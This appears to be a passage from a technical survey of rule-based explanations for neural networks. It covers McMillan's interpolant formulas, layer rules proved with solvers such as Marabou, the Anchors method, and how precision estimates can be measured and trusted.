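McMillan estimates the precision of the pixel formulas at 0.92 by multiplying four probabilities as if they were independent. For a formula with three hidden-layer conjuncts, the pixels predict each conjunct with a precision of about 0.98, and the three conjuncts together predict the digit with about the same precision.

McMillan checked this on the 40,000 training images he had not used in the search. But the network had trained on these images, so it may behave more regularly on them than on new handwriting. He needed a large set because the pixel formulas had an average recall of only 0.005. With about 4,000 images of each digit, that is roughly 20 matching images per formula.

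About 51% of the 1,000 formulas matched none of the 40,000 images, so they had no measurable precision. The other 49% had an average precision of 0.996. Precision was also 0.996 when all the predictions were pooled, or about 80 exceptions among 20,000 matches by the rough count above.

This result is odd because McMillan had just found that low recall reduces precision, and these formulas have far lower recall than the hidden-layer ones. He explains that the search learned each part of a pixel formula separately, on a different patch, rather than fitting the whole formula to a handful of images. Each part has moderate recall and good precision for its own conjunct, and joining the parts raises precision on new images as well as on the search data. McMillan compares this to a random forest, which combines many weak predictors into a strong one, although his predictors are selected to match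 features of one network on one image rather than at random.

The second oddity is that the pixel formulas predict the output better than the hidden-layer formulas they came from. McMillan suggests that because pixels in real digits are correlated, an image that satisfies the pixel formula tends to satisfy the hidden-layer bounds by a wide margin. If the hidden-layer formula requires an activation of at least 3.5, the images that meet the pixel bounds might mostly have activations above 5, which puts them further from the cases where the prediction changes. He infers that a lower α for the pixel step could give simpler formulas with an acceptable loss of precision, but reports no experiment on this.

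The 0.996 figure may also be partly due to which formulas it covers. A formula that matches other images probably comes from a digit written in a common way, and the network makes few surprising predictions about such digits. The formulas that matched no other images probably come from stranger digits, where exceptions seem most likely. So 0.996 is good evidence about formulas for typical digits but no evidence about the half that matched nothing.

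The empty half is also a problem because McMillan wanted explanations that generalise, like the loop invariant b ≥ 1. A formula that is true of one image and no other in 40,000 is much closer to "a = 1 and b = 1", even if it mentions only a dozen pixels.

### Comparison with attribution methods

In 2020, most methods for explaining image classifiers produced a picture in which each pixel's colour showed how much it contributed to the prediction. McMillan compared his pixel formulas with four such methods on the first ten images that the network classified as sevens.

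Three of the methods use gradients or similar quantities, which measure how the output responds to changes in the input. Integrated Gradients adds up this sensitivity along a path from a baseline image to the actual one. DeepLift compares each unit's activation for the actual image with its activation for the baseline and passes the differences back to the pixels. Guided Grad-CAM combines a coarse map of important regions with a finer map of sensitive pixels. The fourth, the Contrastive Explanation Method, looks for a subset of the bright pixels that the network still classifies as a seven, and for dark pixels that would change the prediction if brightened.

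McMillan judged that Integrated Gradients and DeepLift didn't single out any part of the digit, because they marked almost every pixel of the strokes as a positive or negative influence. Guided Grad-CAM marked a smaller area on some images. None of the three showed that dark background pixels mattered, because he used an all-black image as the baseline and a pixel that is black in both images has no difference to explain. The pixel formulas highlighted the corner at the upper right and the dark area around it.

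The Contrastive Explanation Method was better at isolating a region, doing so in five of the ten images. But McMillan observed that someone could draw a 2 consistent with the marked pixels in four of those images, and a 4 in the other. Where the method's explanations did seem precise, he found them too complicated.

All of this is one researcher's visual judgement of ten images of a single digit. McMillan ran no user study, so the comparison doesn't show that people understand the formulas better or could use them to predict what the network will do. The baseline also puts the gradient methods at a disadvantage that another baseline might have avoided.

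His stronger argument is that a formula, unlike a shaded picture, makes a prediction that someone can check. This is true, because we can look for other images that satisfy a formula and count how many the network classifies as sevens, whereas a picture with some pixels coloured yellow doesn't specify which other images it applies to. However, the 99.6% precision he cites in support covers only the formulas that matched at least one image.

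### The Nnitp software and later work

McMillan's Nnitp software works on image classifiers built with the Keras programming library. According to Microsoft, where he worked at the time, active development moved to his own repository in September 2020. The user marks some layers for interpolation and clicks on an image, and the tool finds a formula at the last marked layer before the output. It then prints the formula's precision and recall on both the training and test data.

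Nnitp's *Quick start* guide has an example in which a network misclassifies a picture of a cat. The tool explains the wrong answer with five bounds on units in layer 14:

| | Images satisfying the formula | Exceptions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 67 | 1 | 0.985 |
| Test data | 39 | 5 | 0.872 |

The formula met a precision target of 0.98 on the data used in the search but fell well short of it on new images. One example can't show how common such drops are, and 39 images give only a rough estimate of precision. Still, the drop of 11 percentage points is larger than the MNIST results alone would suggest. Overfitting is a likely cause, because the recall on the training data was only 0.034, about a quarter of the average for the MNIST sevens.

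No other group seems to have published a repetition of the MNIST experiment, and no later paper seems to develop the two search procedures. The closest successors use Craig's theorem in its original, exact form. Labbaf and colleagues use McMillan's 2003 interpolation algorithm as part of their method, but neither they nor Kolárik and colleagues cite his 2020 paper.

Kolárik and colleagues tried something that resembles a sequence interpolant without exceptions. They treated the network as a program whose loop computes each layer from the previous one, and searched for a loop invariant made of bounds on individual units. On small medical networks, the search mostly ran out of time unless they fixed the on or off state of every hidden unit. On the image datasets, including MNIST, it always ran out of time.

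## Can rules over hidden units be learned from data and then proved?

McMillan's search finds short formulas with a few exceptions, while the exact logical methods allow no exceptions but produce long formulas. A third approach is to learn a rule about hidden units from data, which takes little compute, and then use a solver to check whether it has any exceptions. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues tried this in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a year before McMillan's paper. They also used their rules as interpolants, though in the ordinary logical sense.

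### Rules about which units are on

The atomic predicates here are cruder than McMillan's. A unit is "on" if its activation is above zero and "off" if its activation is exactly zero. A pattern lists some units that must be on and some that must be off, and leaves the others free. A layer rule states that a pattern σ at one hidden layer implies some property of the output, such as "the prediction is seven":

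for every input x: if x fits σ, the output for x has the property

"Every input" means every possible combination of input values, including images that look like static and that no dataset contains. For large networks, a proof of this may be out of reach. As a fallback, Gopinath and colleagues accept a pattern if

P(the output has the property | σ) ≥ τ

This is McMillan's condition on precision, with τ in place of α. His other condition has no counterpart, because a layer rule can explain the prediction for any input that fits the pattern, rather than for one particular input.

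Gopinath and colleagues also studied patterns that fix which units are on, from the first hidden layer up to some depth. Once these are fixed, each unit is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the inputs that match the pattern form a convex region with flat sides. Such regions are easy to analyse but often tiny. In a small digit network with ten layers of ten units, some patterns matched thousands of training images and others only one or two. A layer rule joins many such regions, so it can group images of the same digit written in different ways.

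### An example with four hidden units

The paper's running example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden layers of two units each:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₃ = max(0, 0.5h₁ − 0.2h₂)
- h₄ = max(0, −0.5h₁ + 0.1h₂)

The score for class 1 is h₃ − h₄, and the score for class 2 is h₄ − h₃. For the input (1, −1), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0, so h₃ is 1 and h₄ is 0. The scores are 1 and −1, so the network predicts class 1.

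The dataset has five inputs:

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1 (on) | 0 (off) | Class 1 |
| (1, −1) | 2 (on) | 0 (off) | Class 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 (on) | 1 (on) | Class 1 |
| (4, 3) | 1 (on) | 7 (on) | Class 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 (off) | 1 (on) | Class 2 |

A decision tree sorts inputs with a series of yes-or-no tests, each of which here checks whether a certain unit is on. Each path from the top of the tree to an end gives one rule, the conjunction of the test results along it. If the tree tests h₁ first, and h₂ only when h₁ is on, it has three paths. The path "h₁ off" contains only inputs of class 2, "h₁ on and h₂ off" contains only inputs of class 1, and "both on" contains one input of each class. Gopinath and colleagues discard mixed paths like the last one before they attempt a proof.

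To check "h₁ on and h₂ off implies class 1", a solver searches for an input that fits the pattern but isn't predicted as class 1. No such input exists, because when h₂ is 0 and h₁ is positive, h₃ is half of h₁ and h₄ is 0, so class 1 always has the higher score. The rule therefore holds for every pair of input numbers, not only for the two data points it was learned from.

If the tree had tested h₂ first, it would have produced the shorter rule "h₂ off implies class 1". This rule fits the first two inputs in the table and has no exceptions in the dataset, but it is false because the input (−1, 0) turns all four hidden units off and the scores tie at zero. A solver would return a counterexample of this kind.

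When that happens, Gopinath and colleagues strengthen the rule by adding every other unit in the layer whose state is the same for all the supporting inputs. Here h₁ is on for both supporting inputs, so the rule becomes "h₁ on and h₂ off", which the solver can prove. If the stronger rule also fails, they fix every unit in the layer to its state for one supporting input, and if that fails too, they drop the rule. The first step keeps every supporting input from the dataset but makes the rule longer.

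The choice of layer also matters. At the second hidden layer, Gopinath and colleagues give the rule "h₃ on and h₄ off implies class 1", which fits all three class 1 inputs. The condition on h₄ is unnecessary, since h₄ is always off when h₃ is on. The network gives class 1 the higher score exactly when h₃ is on, so "h₃ on" has perfect precision and recall, but only because it restates the last step of the network's calculation. Gopinath and colleagues warn that a rule from a layer too close to the output may be uninteresting for this reason.

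### How the solver works, and how hard its job is

Solvers for these networks use the fact that each unit is either on or off. If we know which units are on, all the arithmetic is linear, and standard methods can quickly check whether any input satisfies a set of linear inequalities. But a network with 300 hidden units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off units, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. Reluplex (the solver in the 2019 experiments) and its successor Marabou therefore extend a method for linear inequalities so that it considers a unit's two cases separately only when needed. A pattern helps by fixing some units as on or off in advance.

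*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that solvers can give exact answers to such questions when the network and the conditions are piecewise linear, but that they often compute loose bounds on the output to save time. The proof is still valid if these bounds exclude the unwanted output; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

No known method for checking rules is fast in every case. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studied how hard it is to check whether a set of rules applies to a network, whether the rules contradict one another, and whether they determine the output for every input. Most versions of these problems are co-NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a counterexample is quick to confirm, but showing that none exists may take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out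 quick proofs for particular rules.

### Collision avoidance for drones

The most convincing results of Gopinath and colleagues are about ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. One version uses 45 neural networks, and they analysed one of these, which has six hidden layers of 50 units. It takes seven numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft, the angle between the two and their speeds, and outputs one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right.

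They ran the network on 384,221 inputs and trained a decision tree for each layer, which took about 45 seconds per layer. One rule for "clear of conflict" at the fifth layer covered 109,417 inputs (an appendix gives 109,147, presumably a typo). The solver couldn't prove the tree's original rule, but it proved a stronger version within five minutes, after two rounds of strengthening.

The researchers then used the stronger rule as an interpolant in a safety proof. The premise A described a range of encounters with a distant aircraft, and the conclusion B was that the network outputs "clear of conflict". Reluplex took about 31 minutes to prove that A implies B directly. With the layer rule σ in between, the proof had two parts:

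| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| σ implies B | 5 minutes |
| A implies σ | 2 minutes |
| Total | 7 minutes |

These times exclude training the trees, which took only 4.5 minutes for all six layers. The first step can also be reused in other proofs with the same conclusion, because they can use the same σ.

McMillan's naive proof has the same two steps but needs an independence assumption. Here neither step has exceptions, so A implies B without one.

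However, the rule that made this work is too long to be a good explanation, since it fixes the state of 48 of the 50 units in the layer. It is still less specific than a list of exact activations, because each unit that is on can take any positive value. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 109,417 inputs fit the strengthened rule.

Two other safety properties were harder because no single rule covered all the relevant inputs. The best rule covered 5,276 of 7,618 training inputs for one property and 256 of 441 for the other. The researchers instead split the input region into many parts and checked these in parallel. For the first property, the longest job took 2 hours 10 minutes, while a direct proof didn't finish in 12 hours. For the second, the longest job took 1 hour 30 minutes, compared with about 5 hours for a direct proof. The parallel times understate the total work because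 a parallel run uses more machines than a direct proof.

Some of the proofs produced readable explanations. Starting from a rule at the second layer and one input that fits it, the researchers dropped input values one at a time as long as a solver confirmed that the remaining values still implied the rule. Both speeds could be dropped, which means that at a certain distance and pair of angles, the network outputs "clear of conflict" however fast the two aircraft are flying. Experts on the system confirmed that this property was valid and new.

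### Using rules without proving them

Gopinath and colleagues tested the probabilistic fallback on a larger MNIST network with eight hidden layers. To save time, the system can output a rule's digit and skip the remaining layers if an image fits a reliable rule at an early layer. They learned rules from the 4,608 units of the first max-pooling layer and kept those with accuracy above τ on 5,000 validation images.

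At τ = 0.98, this saved 22% of the inference time, but accuracy on test images fell from 0.9943 to 0.9903. Errors rose by 70%, from 57 to 97 per 10,000 images, which is about what we would expect from the threshold. Skipping layers can't save more than an image's whole inference time, so at least 22% of the images must have fitted a rule. The extra errors therefore amount to at most 1.8% of those images, just under the 2% that the threshold allows.

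Rules from the second max-pooling layer saved less time but also reduced accuracy less. Proved rules wouldn't have reduced accuracy at all, because a proved rule always gives the same answer as the full network.

### One pattern for a whole class

A tree produces many rules for each class. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, looked instead for a single pattern per digit. They took all the training images of a digit and kept each unit that was on for at least a share δ of them, or off for at least that share. Lowering δ lets more units into the pattern, so fewer images fit it. Their test counts, added up over the ten digits, show the effect:

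| δ | Images of the right digit that fit | Other images that fit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 | 0.997 | 0.782 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.292 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 | 1 | 0.078 |

(These figures use the true digits, not the network's predictions, so they are only close to precision and recall as defined earlier.)

Geng and colleagues used Marabou to prove that no input fitting certain patterns can get the wrong label. One such pattern covered up to 84% of test images, while the small neighbourhoods around training images that such proofs usually cover contained none. The 84% probably refers to the digit with the highest coverage, because 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1 (84%) fit the pattern with δ = 0.99.

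High recall is possible here because the patterns can be long. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), Geng, Wang and colleagues describe the earlier patterns as full of redundant units, and remove units one at a time as long as Marabou can still prove the result. This shortens the pattern and enlarges the proved region. In their example, one type of head-on encounter in ACAS Xu, the network outputs "weak left" for an irregular region of inputs. A pattern learned from that whole region covered 26% of it, and the shortened pattern covered 32%. Neighbourhoods around three reference points covered 4%.

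So a rule doesn't always have to grow to 48 of 50 units to be proved. But shortening a rule takes many calls to the solver, which limits how large the network can be. For VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, Geng and colleagues could estimate which units were essential but couldn't prove the resulting patterns.

### Prophecy

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turns the 2019 method into a software tool. Its rules can now use thresholds, such as "unit 3 is at most 1,778.3", which gives them the same form as McMillan's formulas. The tool can also learn rules for human-named features instead of classes. The paper tries it on CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, without proving the rules.

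On MNIST, they trained a small network whose last two layers have 32 and 10 units, and learned rules for the images that it classified correctly. Two of the rules went to Marabou:

| | Rule for five | Rule for two |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The 10-unit layer | The 32-unit layer |
| Atomic predicates | 12 thresholds | 15 on/off states |
| Training images that fit | 4,332 | 917 |
| Training precision | 100% | 100% |
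| Test precision | 100% | 94.66% |
| Test recall | 78.18% | 18.44% |
| Proof | Complete, in 15 seconds | Partial, after 20 minutes |

The result for five looks like the ideal case of a rule that is precise, broad and proved, but it has two limitations.

The proof covers only some of the inputs that satisfy the rule. Prophecy takes all the training images that fit the rule, records the lowest and highest value of every pixel and every unit in the layer, and uses Marabou to check only inputs that stay within all of these ranges. The ranges form a box around the supporting images, which contains a vast number of images that aren't in the dataset. But a new image of a five falls outside the box if even one pixel is brighter than it was in every supporting image. The 78% recall is for the whole rule, and the paper doesn't report how many test images are inside the box. If the first attempt fails,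 Prophecy narrows the layer's ranges to the values of a single image, and then does the same for the pixel ranges if necessary. The last step always succeeds because it only confirms the network's prediction for that image.

The rule also seems to be about the network's output. A layer of ten units at the end of a digit classifier holds the scores for the ten digits. If the units are in the usual order, the rule requires the score for five to be above 2,202.6 and eight of the other scores to be no higher than 1,778.3. The rule therefore already guarantees that five beats those eight digits, and Marabou only has to exclude nine, which has a limit of 2,664. This may well be why the proof took 15 seconds, and it also makes the rule nearly as empty as "h₃ on" in the small example.

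The rule for the digit two is about a real hidden layer and was much harder to prove. Marabou proved that no input in the box gets a label from four to nine, but ran out of time on zero, one and three. This partial proof is still useful because it rules out six of the nine possible wrong labels. However, the test precision shows that the rule fails on some ordinary images, so no solver could have proved it for all inputs.

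### Interpolants about the input

The exact methods of Labbaf and Kolárik skip the learning step. A solver proves that the input being explained can't get any other prediction, and an interpolation algorithm extracts from that proof a more general formula about the input features. Every input that satisfies the formula gets the same prediction.

Labbaf and colleagues emphasise that their formulas can express relationships between features. Older logical methods give a separate range for each feature, such as an age range and a cholesterol range, while an interpolant can require that one be low enough relative to the other. Their method needs only one call to the solver, whereas VeriX, a leading tool of the older kind, needs one for every feature. As image size grew from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, VeriX's running time rose steeply, while the interpolation method's barely changed.

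Adding layers, however, made the running time of interpolation grow faster than VeriX's. The main tests used small networks, with one hidden layer of 50 units for heart-attack risk, three layers of 10, 20 and 10 units for obesity, and one layer of 200 units for MNIST.

Kolárik and colleagues reduced this problem in 2026 by using the states of the hidden units. A toy network from their appendix shows how. It has three inputs between 0 and 4, and two hidden units:

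- h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₃)
- h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂ − x₃)

The network predicts class 1 if h₁ is at least 4h₂. For the input (1, 1, 3), h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0, so it predicts class 1.

If we fix both units in their states for this input, with h₁ on and h₂ off, the solver no longer has to consider any other combination. To keep the guarantee, the final formula must include the conditions for these states, which are 2x₁ + x₃ > 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃. In this network, these conditions alone guarantee class 1, so the explanation is essentially "x₂ is at most x₁ + x₃", which no set of separate ranges could express.

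Fixing the units excludes some inputs that get the same prediction with h₂ on. The network predicts class 1 whenever x₂ ≤ 1.5x₁ + 1.25x₃, which is a larger region than the explanation covers. For example, the input (1, 2.4, 1) is in that region but doesn't satisfy the explanation. The patterns of Gopinath and colleagues that fix every unit up to some depth have the same limitation.

In larger networks, however, fixing the units tended to give more general explanations. Kolárik and colleagues compared the two approaches on heart-attack networks with one to four layers. Every explanation they computed without fixing the units, but with hints to the solver about likely states, lay inside the corresponding explanation with all units fixed. They suggest that the interpolation algorithm generalises more easily from the simpler problem, so it gets closer to the best possible explanation even though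 fixing the units makes that explanation smaller.

They also tested a compromise, in which they made a small change to the input that altered the prediction, left the units that had switched on or off free, and fixed the rest. This was usually the fastest or second-fastest method. These techniques explained predictions by image classifiers with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 units, on handwritten digits, traffic signs and small photographs, with a limit of 10 or 15 minutes per explanation. The earlier method never finished beyond four layers. Networks with 200 units per layer were much harder, and only some of the methods could handle every depth.

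These formulas can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, depending on the network and the input, while an explanation from VeriX takes up a few kilobytes. Kolárik and colleagues reply that other tools can turn such a formula into a picture within seconds, such as one showing how far each pixel could darken without changing the prediction. The picture is useful, but it is then the explanation, and the formula is only a certificate that the picture is correct.

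### A proof over a region, or a high probability over the data?

A proved rule has a precision of 1 on any distribution where some inputs satisfy its condition. It has no exceptions even if the handwriting changes or someone designs images to fool the network. A precision of 0.98 measured on MNIST can fall to 0 if an attacker chooses inputs only from the 2% that are exceptions.

A proof doesn't show how often the rule applies, though. It is equally valid whether the region contains most handwritten sevens or a single image and some noise. Recall can only be measured on data, and a proved rule needs that measurement as much as a learned one does, taken over the same region that the solver checked.

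The proof is also about an idealised network. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks whose behaviour changes with such details of the machine they run on. All the verifiers tested were vulnerable. These networks were designed to mislead, so the result doesn't suggest that proofs about ordinary networks are usually wrong. But a proof can't be fully trusted if the network's supplier might be hostile.

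A failed proof is harder to interpret than a successful one, because a single counterexample can refute a rule even if nothing like it would ever occur in practice. A rule about digits could have a precision of 0.9999 on real handwriting and still be false for some pattern of grey specks. Making the rule provable would require extra conditions to exclude the specks, and those conditions may have nothing to do with how the network handles real digits.

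Whether a proof is worth a longer formula depends on the inputs. ACAS Xu has seven inputs, most combinations within their ranges describe a possible encounter, and a single exception could mean a collision, so it makes sense to require a proof and accept 48 conditions. When the input is an image of 784 pixels, almost all possible inputs are meaningless, and a formula with three conditions and two exceptions in a hundred is more likely to help someone understand why the network classified an image as a seven.

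## How is precision measured, and how far can the estimate be trusted?

To count a formula's exceptions, we first have to choose which inputs to check. Precision is defined using a probability distribution over all inputs, but nobody knows, for example, how probable each possible picture of a digit is. Researchers have used three substitutes for this distribution: a dataset, random variants of a single input, and a statistical model fitted to data.

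### One rule, three precisions

McMillan measures precision by counting inputs in a dataset, as Gopinath and colleagues do for their layer rules. McMillan assumes the dataset is a random sample from an unknown distribution, so he treats a formula's precision as a hypothesis, which he forms on one set of images and tests on another.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) instead generates variants of the input being explained. An anchor is a conjunction of statements about the input, such as "the review contains 'not' and 'bad'". Its precision is the share of variants satisfying the anchor that get the same prediction as the original. For text, the method keeps the anchor's words and replaces others with similar words of the same part of speech. For an image, it keeps the anchor's regions and pastes another picture over the rest. For a row of a table, it keeps the anchor's entries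 and takes the others from a different row.

*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) fits a probability model to the data. It holds some of the input's features at their actual values and uses the model to generate likely values for the rest. Precision is the share of these generated inputs that get the same prediction as the original input.

The same rule can have a different precision under each approach. Suppose a classifier calls a restaurant review positive if it contains at least two of the words "great", "fresh" and "friendly". We want to explain its prediction for a review that contains all three, and the candidate rule is "the review contains 'great'". In an invented dataset, 50 reviews contain "great":

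| Other words in the review | Reviews | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "Fresh" and "friendly" | 10 | Positive |
| "Fresh" only | 19 | Positive |
| "Friendly" only | 19 | Positive |
| Neither | 2 | Negative |

In the dataset, the rule has a precision of 48/50, or 0.96. If we create variants of the review by deleting each of the other two words with probability 1/2, the prediction changes only when both are deleted, so the precision is 0.75. If we fit a model that matches the frequency of each word in the dataset (29 in 50 for each) but treats the two words as independent, the chance that both are missing is 0.42 × 0.42, or about 0.18, so the precision is about 0.82. With a threshold of 0.95, we would accept the rule only in the first case.

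All of these figures are calculated correctly. They differ because reviewers who write "great" nearly always add one of the other words, and only the dataset fully reflects this habit. A better fitted model would also learn the habit, and its figure would move towards 0.96.

Precision measured on variants of an input also depends on which input we start from, unlike precision measured on the dataset. If the review had contained only "great" and "fresh", the same rule would have had a precision of 0.5 on variants made by deleting words.

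### Which inputs should count?

The dataset seems the natural choice for estimating how often a formula will hold on ordinary inputs, but it may contain too few matches. Half of McMillan's pixel formulas, for example, held for none of 40,000 images. With variants or fitted models, we can always generate more inputs.

Many variants are strange. In a table of census records, a variant might keep the anchor's "relationship = husband" and take every other value from the record of a 17-year-old girl. Ribeiro and colleagues describe their image variants as "admittedly bizarre". When they put parts of a beagle into scenes where the dog had a human body or was under water, a network still predicted "beagle" with high confidence. This shows that the network doesn't need the dog's legs, but not how often the rule fails on photographs that people actually take.

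Wang and colleagues measured how much the choice can matter. They trained decision forests and used Anchors to generate explanations with a target precision of 0.95. They then measured each explanation's precision again on 10,000 inputs generated by their fitted model. The anchors averaged 0.98 on tabular census data but 0.66 on images of threes and fives, where guessing would be right about half the time. On the same images, explanations of the same size from their own method averaged 0.86, and its ten-pixel explanations averaged 0.99.

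That comparison favours the paper's own method, because its explanations were chosen and scored with the same fitted model. The model also only approximates real handwriting. Still, small errors in the model are unlikely to explain a drop from 0.95 to 0.66, and it makes sense that variants of a table row, which reuse real entries, would be more realistic than random changes to pixels.

Precision estimates aren't always reliable for tables, though. *Anchors* reports average precision on real held-out data for three tables and three types of classifier. It ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, and two of the nine results were below the 95% target. In *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), anchors with the same target failed to be both precise and short, whether the test inputs followed the data's distribution or were drawn uniformly from all possible inputs.

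A fitted model has another advantage, which is that it sometimes allows a guarantee without counting. Suppose a classifier gives each input a score and predicts "positive" when the score is at least T. Let E be the average score over inputs that satisfy the explanation, U the highest score any of them can get, and p the precision. Inputs with the wrong prediction score below T, and the others score at most U, so E is less than T(1 − p) + Up. Rearranging gives

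p > (E − T) / (U − T)

If T is 0.5, U is 1 and E is 0.95, the precision must be above 0.9. Wang and colleagues use this bound because the average score is much easier to compute under their model than the precision. The guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

### How Anchors decides when to stop sampling

Ribeiro and colleagues can't test every variant, so they sample, and each sample means running the classifier again. Their procedure tries to use as few runs as possible. It builds an anchor one condition at a time, as McMillan's search does, and for every candidate it keeps an estimated precision with a lower and an upper confidence bound. Choosing the next condition works like this:

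1. Take the candidate with the highest estimate, and the rival with the highest upper bound.
2. Sample one more variant for each, and update their bounds.
3. Stop when the rival's upper bound is no more than 0.1 above the leader's lower bound.

The procedure then compares the winner with the threshold, usually 0.95. If the threshold lies between the winner's two bounds, it keeps sampling. It accepts the anchor once the lower bound rises above 0.95, and adds another condition if the upper bound falls below it. (The full version keeps ten candidates at each stage, and prefers the anchor with the highest coverage.)

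For a single rule chosen in advance, 59 sampled variants without an exception are enough to show a precision of at least 0.95 with 95% confidence. A rule with a precision of exactly 0.95 would pass 59 tests in a row with probability 0.95⁵⁹, which is just under 0.05. Anchors needs more samples because it compares many candidates and checks the bounds repeatedly.

The number of samples needed depends heavily on the type of bound. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented an earlier version of the method, which compared candidates using Hoeffding bounds, whose width depends only on the number of samples. With those bounds, a single rule would need 600 clean samples rather than 59. The 2018 method uses bounds that narrow as the estimate approaches 0 or 1, so they are tighter for precise rules, whose estimates are close to 1.

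Sampling can still be slow. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) found that Anchors took 513 seconds on average to explain one prediction by the eight-billion-parameter language model Llama 3. They cut this to 59 seconds by starting from rules that had worked for similar texts. But they set the permitted chance of error to 0.6, which they describe as the default, whereas the 2018 paper used 0.05. Under their definition, this requires only 40% confidence that the precision reaches 0.95. For a single rule, ten samples that all keep the original prediction would be enough, so the confidence condition adds very little assurance.

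### What happens with text

For text, the software that Ribeiro and colleagues released doesn't work the way their paper describes. By default, it replaces each word outside the anchor with a placeholder for an unknown word, with probability 1/2. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) analyzed the consequences in *A Sea of Words*.

One of their examples is a classifier that calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor is "very" and "good", as we would hope. Now suppose the review contains "good" once and "very" several times. If the anchor is "good" alone, the prediction changes only when every "very" disappears:

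| Times "very" appears | Chance that all disappear | Precision of "good" alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.969 |

When "very" occurs five times, "good" alone passes the threshold of 0.95. Anchors selects shorter rules where it can, so it drops "very" from the explanation, even though the classifier depends on the word as much as before. Lopardo and colleagues ran the actual software 100 times on such cases and found that the word disappeared at the fifth occurrence, with some random variation.

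They also found that anchors become nearly arbitrary when the classifier is confident. In one test, they compared each anchor with the words that most influenced a simple classifier of Yelp reviews. The overlap (shared words divided by the number of words in either list) averaged 0.80 for reviews that the classifier gave a probability below 0.75, but only 0.35 across all the positive reviews. A confident prediction stays the same when many words are removed, so many different anchors pass the threshold. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) note in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* that the software isn't designed to return the best one.

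The base-rate problem from the email filter also applies here. If 94% of a review's variants get the same prediction whatever words we keep, an anchor with a precision of 0.95 has a lift of about 1.01.

Anchors for different predictions can also conflict when one input satisfies both. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely because anchors are highly precise. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their experiments on three datasets with four types of classifier, and found conflicts in all twelve combinations.

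If both rules had a precision of 0.95 on the same distribution, conflicts would be rare. An input that satisfies both rules must be an exception to at least one of them. If each rule covers 10% of inputs, each has exceptions on at most 0.5%, so the rules can overlap on at most 1%. This limit doesn't apply when we measure each rule on its own set of variants, because the overlap may be common in real data but rare among the variants.

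*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) used a formal reasoner to check the explanations that Anchors produced for tree-based classifiers. It classed an explanation as "optimistic" if at least one counterexample existed among all possible inputs. Over 80% were optimistic on four of the five datasets, and 3% on the other. This shows that anchors aren't proofs, but it doesn't show that they miss their precision target, because a rule with a precision of 0.95 is expected to have counterexamples.

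### What a small number of cases can show

Whichever inputs we count, we measure precision on only a sample of them. Suppose a formula holds for 20 test images and the network makes the expected prediction on all 20. The measured precision is 1, but a formula with a true precision of 0.86 would get the same result about 5% of the time, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. We can say only with 95% confidence that the true precision is at least 0.86.

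The same reasoning gives the number of clean cases needed for any target. To show a precision of at least 0.98, we need 0.98ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least 149. Exceptions raise the requirement quickly:

| Exceptions found | Cases needed to show at least 0.95 | Cases needed to show at least 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 |
| 2 | 124 | 313 |

The invented example at the start, a formula for sevens, held for all but two of 125 images. Its measured precision is therefore 0.984, but the sample is only large enough to establish that the true precision is at least 0.95.

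An interval can also help show whether a formula missed its precision target by chance. Nnitp's formula for the misclassified cat had five exceptions among 39 test images, which gives a 95% interval of 0.73 to 0.96 for its true precision. The interval is wide but excludes the target of 0.98, so the shortfall is probably not just bad luck with the test images.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent draws from the distribution we care about. Frames from one video are not independent, so a hundred of them give much less information about precision than a hundred separate pictures.

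### Pooling many formulas

Combining formulas that each have little support can make their precision look more secure. McMillan's pixel formulas, for example, have a pooled precision of 0.996, based on about 20,000 matches with only about 80 exceptions.

The precision estimate of 0.996 is reliable only as an average. The 490 or so formulas that matched anything had about 41 matches each. If four of them were wrong half the time, they would account for all 80 exceptions, and the other 486 could be perfect. The average would still be 0.996, but someone who received one of the four bad explanations would be badly misled. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) calls the precision of one anchor its "local sufficiency" and the average over all anchors "global sufficiency".

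The pooled figure is also less certain than one from 20,000 independent tests, because the same image can match many formulas. For example, one oddly written seven might be an exception to a dozen of them.

Pooling is useful for estimating how reliable the method is for a typical explanation, but to show that a particular formula is reliable, we need enough cases that satisfy it.

### Picking the best of thousands

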